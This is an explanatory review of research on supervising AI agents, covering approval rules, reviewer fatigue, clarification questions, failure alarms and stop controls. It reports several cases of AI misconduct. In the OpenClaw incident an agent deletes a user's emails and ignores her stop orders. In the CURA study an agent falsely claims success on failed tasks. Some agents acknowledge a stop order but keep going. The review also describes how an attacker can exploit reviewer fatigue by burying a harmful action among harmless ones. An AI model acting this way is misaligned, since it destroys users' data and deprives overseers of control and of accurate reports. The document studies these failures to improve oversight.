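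Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without affecting any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was understandable, because they did not know in advance which actions would come up.

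Yan could not establish why people in this group approved more of the requests they saw. Part of the difference arose because "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions that more cautious participants might have refused. These blocked actions cannot explain the lower total, which includes them. Late in recruitment, Yan added participants only to the rules group, but the result was similar in the original, randomly assigned sample.

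In the automatic review group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them anyway. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three actions that the tasks required, which human review allowed through.

Approval was not always a mistake, however, because users are entitled to extend a task. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people might welcome. It is harder to explain in this way why participants in the group with rules approved 24 of 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have found it easier to say yes because there were no real consequences.

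Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a permission system protects the user.

### How developers decide

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle real approval requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving actions defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

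People generally decided whether to approve an action by looking for signs of risk instead of working out everything it would do. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to approve read-only access. In addition, 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer.

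Such signs work best for commands that look risky, and would not single out a routine script that mishandled the clinic's blank records.

These answers are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong opinions about permissions. The answers seem inconsistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read. It is similarly unclear whether habit or justified trust explains Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically.

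Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product that learns from past answers can permanently allow a kind of request that the user approved only through inattention. For example, someone may approve the same kind of request 20 times because they are tired or have a deadline, and the software may treat this as a lasting preference.

### Making fewer and better requests

Requests about actions that cannot do much harm are the easiest to remove. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by letting the agent write to a scratch folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%.

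If a user already knows they would refuse an action, a deny rule is better than an approval request because it doesn't depend on their attention later. For actions that software can undo, the check can come afterwards. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a command that its approver blocks and tells the agent why it was blocked. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel reversible actions.

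*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to show why removing requests could make a system safer. It imagines a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until they have answered *C* requests, and then begins to tire. After *ℓ* requests, the probability that they catch a dangerous action is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate is 100% up to the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward. The simulation applies these rates to 125 coding actions, each scored for risk by a language model. Actions above a chosen score go to the reviewer and the rest run automatically. Setting that score too high lets dangerous actions run without review, but setting it too low tires the reviewer before the dangerous actions arrive.

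| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action for review was less safe than sending about two-thirds. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

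The exact percentages are not a guide to real settings, because the fatigue curve is an assumption and a person should have checked or blocked two-thirds of the test actions, far more than in ordinary work. The labels are also debatable, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

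The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Sending them fewer requests would not have made them reliable, so the information shown in each request matters too.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient and the tool are acceptable, but the agent filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier. The clinic's researcher would face the same problem if the report for the managers contained patients' records.

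Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
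| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, people saw a single statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. The user's original restriction appeared above it, with links to the steps that supported the statement. People approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions as with the short description, but took twice as long and found the work more demanding. The extra time and effort are easier to justify for a few important actions than for every command.

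Most of the improvement came from adding information, and it is uncertain whether organizing it around the consequence helped further. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary also depends on software correctly tracing where a file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a user would get no warning about the rest.

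Participants in these studies probably caught a larger share of unsafe actions than users would in ordinary work. Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe actions, and Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action refused 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were much more common in the first two. Half of the requests were unsafe in one and seven of 18 went too far in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. Someone using an assistant that is right 99% of the time has just as little reason to expect the next request to be wrong.

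## When the assistant should pause and ask

Approval gates stop an assistant at the same kinds of action every time, even when the user has nothing to add. They also let through decisions that look routine, such as how to treat odd values in a dataset. Some designers therefore let the assistant, or software around it, decide when to consult the user. The assistant can then ask open questions instead of yes-or-no ones, and ask rarely enough that people have a reason to read them.

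### What a good question looks like

*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, compares three responses to a request to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another asked about side issues and took three turns to get to the sorting order. A third assumed the user wanted the items sorted by ID in ascending order and wrote the code.

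A research assistant could respond in the same three ways to the instruction "remove outliers". In this invented example, the clinic has tried a new appointment schedule, and the researcher asks the assistant to remove outliers and compare waiting times. There are ten waits for each schedule, in minutes:

- Old schedule: 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 21, 24, 30
- New schedule: 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 15, 90, 999

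The front desk enters 999 when nobody recorded the time. The 90-minute wait was real, because the new schedule double-booked a doctor.

| What "outlier" could mean | Values removed | Average wait, old schedule | Average wait, new schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry that is not a real time | 999 | 18 | 20 |
| A value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of its group | 90 and 999 | 18 | 11.25 |
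| A value more than three standard deviations from its group's average | None | 18 | 117.9 |

The third result is absurd, so the researcher would probably notice it. The second is more dangerous because it looks plausible and comes from a common statistical rule. Under that rule, the new schedule seems to save almost seven minutes, but the average wait rose by two. If the assistant picks the rule without telling the researcher, the clinic may adopt a worse schedule.

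An assistant checking whether a new schedule shortens waits should look at the data before asking about outliers. It can then ask, "Two waits stand out, 999 and 90 minutes. Is 999 a code for a missing time, and did someone really wait 90 minutes?" The researcher can answer quickly, and the answer isn't in the spreadsheet. Asking "How should I handle outliers?" would leave the researcher to find them. The assistant should mention that the answer affects the comparison, but probably not in which direction, because knowing that might tempt someone who hopes the new schedule works to call the 90-minute wait an error.

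An assistant can ask a question and keep working while it waits for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine details from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This is useful for overnight runs, provided the model correctly identifies which decisions are consequential.

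### Weighing an answer against an interruption

One simple method is to have the model rate how much the request leaves open. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. The agent must ask if its rating reaches a set threshold. The rating measures how unclear the request is, but not how much depends on the answer.

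A prompt in *IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, tells the model to weigh a better report against the burden and delay of asking. The model may ask up to two questions, which should be about high-level matters rather than technical details. At the clinic, that last instruction could keep the assistant from asking about 999.

Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, replace this kind of judgment with a calculation. Their system, SteER, splits a research question into narrower ones, level by level. At each point it has several directions it could explore. It can pursue them all, or pause so that the user can choose among them and suggest others. It pauses when the expected gain is greater than the cost of interrupting:

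cost = *C*₀ × (1 + *n* / *T*)

gain = the sum of (*E* − *U*) over the directions the user would drop

*C*₀ is the user's basic dislike of interruptions, *n* is the number of earlier pauses in this branch of the research, and *T* is the number the user would tolerate there. *E* is the work a direction would require, on a scale from 0 to 1. *U* is its estimated usefulness, which combines how well it matches the user's interests with smaller bonuses for neglected topics and new information. SteER assumes the user would drop any direction whose best-case usefulness is below the leading direction's worst case.

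Suppose two weak directions have usefulness 0.3 and 0.2. Near the start of a three-level investigation, each has an *E* of about 0.93, because it would lead to many further searches. The gain from asking is 0.63 + 0.73 = 1.36. With *C*₀ at 0.7, the threshold for a first pause is 0.7, so SteER asks. If the user would tolerate one question in that branch, the threshold for a second pause is 1.4, and SteER would continue without asking. At the last level, *E* is only 0.5 and the gain is 0.5, which is below the threshold even for a first pause. SteER is therefore more likely to ask early, when a question can save the most work.

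The formula counts only the work saved by dropping directions. It leaves out the value of new ideas from the user and of correcting mistakes within a promising direction, so it would put the benefit of asking what 999 means at zero.

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions with simulated users. Its reports scored 85.7 out of 100 for covering what the user cared about, compared with 79.5 for the best competing system. SteER started with one sentence about the user, while that competitor had a full description. However, SteER's simulated users chose directions using the same checklist that an AI judge used to grade the reports, and real users rarely know what they want that exactly.

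With *C*₀ at 0.4 or above, SteER averaged fewer than three pauses per run. A language model left to decide when to pause did so far more often. Twelve graduate students compared finished reports and judged SteER's the better match to the user's interests in about 86% to 90% of comparisons. They saw only the reports, so the study does not show whether people would find the interruptions worthwhile.

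### Scheduling checks in advance

An agent can also pause at points chosen based on its error rate, whether or not it has doubts. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, people typically searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps. Checking earlier takes time but shortens both the search and the repeated work.

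Their model estimates the chance that each step is right and the time needed to check, search and redo it. It works backward from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. In their shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the agent would get all eight right only 34% of the time. Each step took 20 seconds. If the first step was wrong, someone who checked only at the end would wait 160 seconds for the agent to redo the work, compared with 80 seconds for someone who checked after step four.

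Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant tried both scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

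Participants did not try a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway, so the experiment is stronger evidence for checking earlier than for the calculation. They also spent most of the measured time waiting for the agent, which matters less to a researcher who does other work meanwhile.

In the model, a person who checks a wrong result will recognize it. In the study of eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. The model also requires a clear difference between right and wrong results, which many research decisions lack. Still, the finding about early mistakes suggests checking an analysis after the assistant has cleaned the data and before it builds on them.

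### Learning when a user wants to be asked

People differ in how often they want to be consulted. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. They built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that learns from each developer's approvals, refusals and corrections.

Hedwig first applies any fixed rules, such as never changing a certain folder. A statistical model then scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, past decisions on similar actions and the agent's confidence. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary for later inspection. Only actions scoring below 0.20 prompted a question to the developer. The developer can withdraw trust in one area without resetting it in the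 others.

The test covered two small programming tasks with 11 file changes and used invented decision histories instead of real developers. For a cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four changes required a question. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer, the judge decided that none of the changes required a question. Claude Code asked no questions and Hedwig asked four.

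The study ran each condition only once, so it is more a demonstration than a comparison. One result is also puzzling, because the model gave more weight to automatically approving risky types of change after learning from the cautious developer, who refused them. Either the paper misreports the direction or the model learned the opposite of what it should have.

Salerno and colleagues raised a larger concern about learning from inattentive approvals. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help, but nobody has tested this with real users. The next section covers other work on predicting when a user will intervene.

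### Whether agents notice that information is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents recognize an incomplete request. They took 500 real software problems and had a language model write a vaguer version of each. Agents received either the full or the vague version and could question a simulated user who had the full one.

The table shows four of the six models under two prompts. One prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the other told it that asking was critical to success. "Missed" is the share of vague requests on which the agent did not ask, and "unnecessary" is the share of complete requests on which it did.

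| Model | Missed, allowed to ask | Unnecessary, allowed to ask | Missed, urged to ask | Unnecessary, urged to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Sonnet 4 became better at telling vague requests from complete ones without asking more unnecessary questions. The vague versions often lacked error messages and code, so many of these gaps should have been easy to notice.

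Agents did better when they asked questions. In a separate test that required every agent to ask, they solved up to 74% more of the vague problems than they did without answers. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved with full descriptions. The Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they could not find there, averaging about four questions per problem compared with Qwen's six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a real user might not know.

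Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system solved 69.4% of a similar set of vague problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

Newer models still have this problem. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents built on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's, often miss necessary questions. The paper's own method searches broadly for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. It struck the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding useless ones with all four models tested.

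All three studies concern software. A research instruction such as "remove outliers" may be harder to recognize as incomplete, because it sounds complete and the assistant can carry it out without an error message.

### Problems the assistant does not report

An assistant can ask only about problems it recognizes, and the user learns of them only if the assistant reports them. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) examined an agent's attempts at 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed to complete 71 tasks, but claimed success at the end of 64 of those runs. In 61 of the 64, it mentioned no obstacle. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

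The agent often recorded its difficulties in its trace while working. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," before declaring the task done. Someone who read only the final message would have missed that warning. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

A laboratory could tell its assistant to end every report with a list of missing files, failed steps and substituted methods. But the assistant might not follow the instruction, and if it leaves out a problem, the user has no sign of the omission.

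### Alarms that watch behavior

Kumar and colleagues therefore built an alarm outside the agent. It tracks signs such as how much text the agent writes, how often it announces a new approach, and whether its timing and screens differ from those of successful runs. At each step *t*, the software combines these signs into a score *S* and updates a running total *W*:

*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*) − 0.5)

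The total rises after suspicious steps and falls after normal-looking ones. If every step scored 1.5, the total would rise by 1 each time and pass the alarm threshold of 16.97 at step 17. The researchers set that threshold using successful runs, so that no more than 10% of such runs should set off the alarm.

In the test, the alarm went off in 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failed ones, typically 31 steps before the end. There were about 49 alarms, 30 of them for real failures. If an assistant failed only once in 100 runs and the same rates held, about 94% of alarms would be false. Much of the alarm's ability to detect failures comes from the length of the run. At similar false-alarm rates, the full system caught 41% of failures, while an alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34%.

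An alarm could pause the run and call a person, but Kumar and colleagues used it to bring in a stronger AI model instead. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm triggered the switch on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model planned all 70 from the start. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without the stronger model.

The alarm caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 22% in the web browser and none in document editing, where failures often happened quickly and with few signs of trouble. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style, and its behavior looked normal. An assistant that deleted the clinic's 90-minute wait with one line of ordinary code would be just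 as hard for the alarm to detect.

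## Watching a run and interrupting it

If an assistant goes wrong without asking a question or triggering an alert, the user has to step in. An interruption works only if the user notices the problem in time, the software carries out the command, and the assistant follows any new instruction.

### What an interruption does to a run

The clinic's researcher might look at the trace halfway through a run and see that the assistant has dropped 300 rows. The table shows five ways to respond.

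| Interruption | What happens to the run | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The software stops calling the model but keeps the work so far | A script that has already started may keep running |
| Redirect | The user adds an instruction and the agent continues | The agent may change its next steps but keep results that rest on the old instruction |
| Take over | The user edits a file or does a step personally, then may hand control back | The agent may not notice what the user changed |
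| Roll back | The software restores an earlier version of the files | This cannot recall an email or undo a change in an outside system |
| Stop | The software ends the run | Other programs or agents that the assistant started may continue |

Pressing a stop button can halt the model and prevent its next action, but it may not stop the current one, because other software executes the model's tool calls.

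*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions for the software around a model, based mainly on building one such program. One rule is that no new tool or request should start after the user presses Stop. Joshi's program passed tests of that rule but failed a broader check on stopping. In all three trials, the program reported "aborted" after Ctrl-C was pressed, but the command kept running.

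*Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures in multi-agent systems, compares common toolkits for building agents and finds similar gaps. When a user cancels a run in OpenAI's toolkit, some kinds of tool stop at the next point where they would wait, but others run to the end. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep working on it. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

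A computing job on a university cluster could therefore keep using up the project's budget after the assistant's screen shows that the run has ended. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates, so that a stop can reach all of them. It also recommends a safe way to resume if the interruption was unnecessary.

Rolling back a run is also risky because it can repeat actions already taken. In CrewAI, replaying a run from a saved point repeats every later task, so if one of those tasks sends an email, the recipient could get it twice. After stopping or rolling back a run, a researcher should check for jobs still running and messages already sent instead of relying on the on-screen status.

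### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the safety researcher from the section on approvals whose agent deleted emails without permission. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her personal email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had already handled a test inbox well for weeks.

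Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, the most text it can take into account at once. The software then replaced the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during this step, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

When the agent began removing emails, Yue twice told it to stop, in different words. It carried on, and she could not halt it from her phone. She ran to the computer running it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended the processes by hand. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent started wiping the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts rely on what Yue posted.

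Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognizes a plain "stop" as a command. If they were right, her longer messages may have reached the model only as text to interpret. Both of her safeguards, the instruction to wait and the order to stop, would then have depended on the model following them.

A reliable stop control has to work outside the conversation and from wherever the user is likely to be. Standing instructions also need protection from compaction. Joshi says the software should reload them from their original source after each summary. For an action as damaging as deleting personal email, a deny rule would be even safer.

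### Tests of stopping and redirecting

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, counts it as a failure if an agent agrees to stop but then continues. An agent also fails if, after a stop signal, it carries out an action that was already queued, publishes results, or resumes without permission.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures whether an agent stops separately from whether it acknowledges the order to stop. In the experiment, an agent checks the health of a server and, after its first or second command, receives an order to halt. It counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands, whatever its final message says. Users can apply the same standard by checking the trace for new tool calls instead of relying on the agent's acknowledgment.

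Redirecting an agent is harder for it than stopping, because it has to combine the new instruction with work already under way. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested redirection on 165 tasks on test versions of websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. For each task, a language model wrote an initial request with something missing, wrong or unnecessary, and then a message correcting it. The agent received the correction about 60% of the way through the task.

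When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request on 55% of tasks, compared with 13% if it never received the message. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, met it on about 22% with the message. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Runs that failed both with and without the message tended to use much more text after an interruption, so a burst of activity does not mean the agent has adapted. A user who sees no progress after several actions may do better to stop the run and restart with a corrected request.

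These results probably understate what newer models can do. They also do not measure how much harm the late timing did, because the main comparison is with agents that never got the message, not with agents that had the full request from the start. The test was easy in one respect, because none of the messages invalidated earlier work. At the clinic, by contrast, learning that a blank means a missed appointment would force the assistant to redo its cleaning, comparison and chart.

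### Research tools built for interruption

Many deep research products give users little chance to redirect a search. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users for *InterDeepResearch*. One said they could "only watch helplessly" as the work moved away from what they wanted. Several research groups have built alternatives.

ResearStudio (Yang and Weng, 2025) shows its plan as a document that the user can edit while the system works. While paused, the software makes no further calls to the model, and the user can change the plan, correct code or data, and run commands before letting the agent continue. A history of file changes lets the user restore an earlier version. Yang and Weng report a score of about 70% on the GAIA benchmark, but nobody intervened in those runs. They acknowledge that they have not measured the benefit of human control, and that continuous monitoring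 is tiring and requires expertise.

InterDeepResearch has a stop button and lets the user steer by sending a message. It also draws a graph of how the steps depend on each other and can trace a claim back to its sources. Fifteen frequent users of deep research tools gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for making the research process visible and 4.4 for flexible steering. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings show that people liked the controls but not that their research improved. One participant wanted to delete earlier material from the agent's context, and another wanted to edit it. Either option could help after a mistake, since the agent might otherwise keep using the faulty material.

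The best evidence that steering can improve answers comes from Deep Cognition, which lets users pause the research, read the agent's reasoning and add guidance. *Interaction as Intelligence* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 22 difficult web-search questions in Chinese.

| System | People steering | Correct answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Cognition | Four with graduate-level education | 16 (72.7%) |
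| Deep Cognition | Four with middle-school-level knowledge | 10 (45.5%) |
| Deep Cognition | None | 9 (40.9%) |
| Gemini Deep Research | None | 9 (40.9%) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | None | 9 (40.9%) |

The less knowledgeable group had the same controls but got only one more question right than the system did alone. This suggests that a pause button is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to correct. The test was small, though, and the graduates may have worked out some of the answers themselves instead of improving the agent's search.

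In a separate study, 13 graduate students used Deep Cognition on questions of their own and put the same questions to other products. They rated Deep Cognition well above Gemini for ease of interruption (4.35 against 3.31 out of 5), but they found the two systems' reports equally helpful and Gemini's more relevant (4.62 against 3.77). Interaction raised the average rating of Deep Cognition's reports from 2.52 to 4.10, but this mostly brought a system that was weak on its own up to the level of a strong competitor.

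The students were most involved when clarifying the question and when they had something specific to contribute, such as a paper or a website. They tended to leave browsing and summarizing to the system.

### How often people interrupt a coding agent

Anthropic's autonomy study measured how users' supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, before automatic review became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of runs among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

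Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users interrupted more on complex tasks too, but their rate rose more slowly, and Claude asked for clarification more often than they interrupted. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed runs by reason. The table gives the most common reasons users interrupted and the most common reasons Claude stopped. Reasons in the same row do not correspond to each other.

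| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
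| To get approval before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Claude's frequent questions suggest that it has some sense of when it is uncertain. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". People who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less, so the figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users walk away. But supervision could still be weaker overall. Someone who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Once that person turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes the main way to object during a run, so interruptions may rise even if the person objects to fewer actions.

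Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users and may have behaved differently from the start. The technology news site The Decoder was more cautious than Anthropic in its conclusion, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Users interrupt many runs for reasons other than catching mistakes. If 32% of interruptions are to provide context or corrections among both experienced and new users, experienced users interrupt to provide them in about 3% of runs and new users in under 2%.

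The larger problem is that nobody counted the mistakes that users let pass. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in six of 100 runs and the user interrupts three of those six. An experienced user's agent, working on harder tasks, goes wrong in 20 of 100 runs and the user interrupts six of those 20. The experienced user interrupts twice as often but catches only 30% of the runs that go wrong, compared with 50% for the new user. To find out whether experienced users really catch a larger or smaller share, Anthropic would need to check a sample of uninterrupted runs for errors.

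Results from the company's own staff have the same limitation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with the agent improving and needing less help, but Claude judged whether each task succeeded, so an error it overlooked could count as a success.

People who use Anthropic's models through other companies' software seem to supervise difficult work less than simple work. They were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

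### Predicting when people will step in

People differ greatly in how they supervise the same agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each completing 20 web tasks with an agent's help, for a dataset called CowCorpus. Everyone did the same 10 tasks, such as searching for a job or a flight, and chose the other 10 themselves. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6.

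Guo and colleagues found four patterns:

- **Hands-off** users rarely intervened.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and alternated control with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users made short interventions, typically earlier in the task, and then handed control back.

Participants stepped in to correct errors, to help with web pages the agent could not operate, and to express preferences they had not thought to mention. Some preferences became clear only when the agent acted against them. For example, participants might not name a toothpaste brand until they saw the agent choosing one.

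The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the person would intervene. Training raised accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but from a very low starting point. The best model was 85.3% accurate. Always predicting that nobody will intervene would be exactly as accurate, because people intervened on only about one step in seven.

A better measure for rare events is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed interventions and false predictions. The best trained model scored 0.302 on interventions, compared with 0.257 for predicting one at every step. It was better than either simple rule, but still far from reliable.

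An agent that used the predictions to decide when to consult the user received ratings 36.8% higher than the earlier version's. Sixteen people rated the new agent, and four of them had also used the old one. The comparison was not randomized, and it measured satisfaction rather than the number of errors caught.

A deeper problem with using such a model for oversight is that it learns when people did intervene rather than when they should have. If the users in its training data all overlooked dropped rows, the model would learn to continue without asking when an assistant drops rows.

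### What people miss while watching

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand began to miss more of them within half an hour. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested people in a flight simulation where automation monitored the engines and sometimes failed. People who also had other tasks missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did well in both conditions. A researcher who answers email while a usually reliable assistant works is in the same position as the people who missed the most failures.

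Even people who notice a problem may not intervene. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of pilots on an unstable approach, coming in to a runway too fast or at the wrong angle. They have the control and authority to abandon the approach, and a clear rule requires them to, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people supervising an agent on websites that used manipulative tricks, such as preselected harmful settings and misleadingly worded questions. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They supervised by watching a recording, which they could pause, and skipped the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

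On ten of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising. On two they avoided it less often, and on the other four everyone avoided it in both conditions. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% on the task with harmful default settings, and fell from 40% to 25% on one that forced people to register for an account. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are uncertain.

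Participants often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they had not recognized. Better detection does not explain the gain, since they reported noticing a manipulation on 34% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 41% of those they did alone. They lost nothing by ending a task, whereas a researcher might lose hours of work. Some of the gain may also be due to Operator itself, since the comparison was with people working without an agent.

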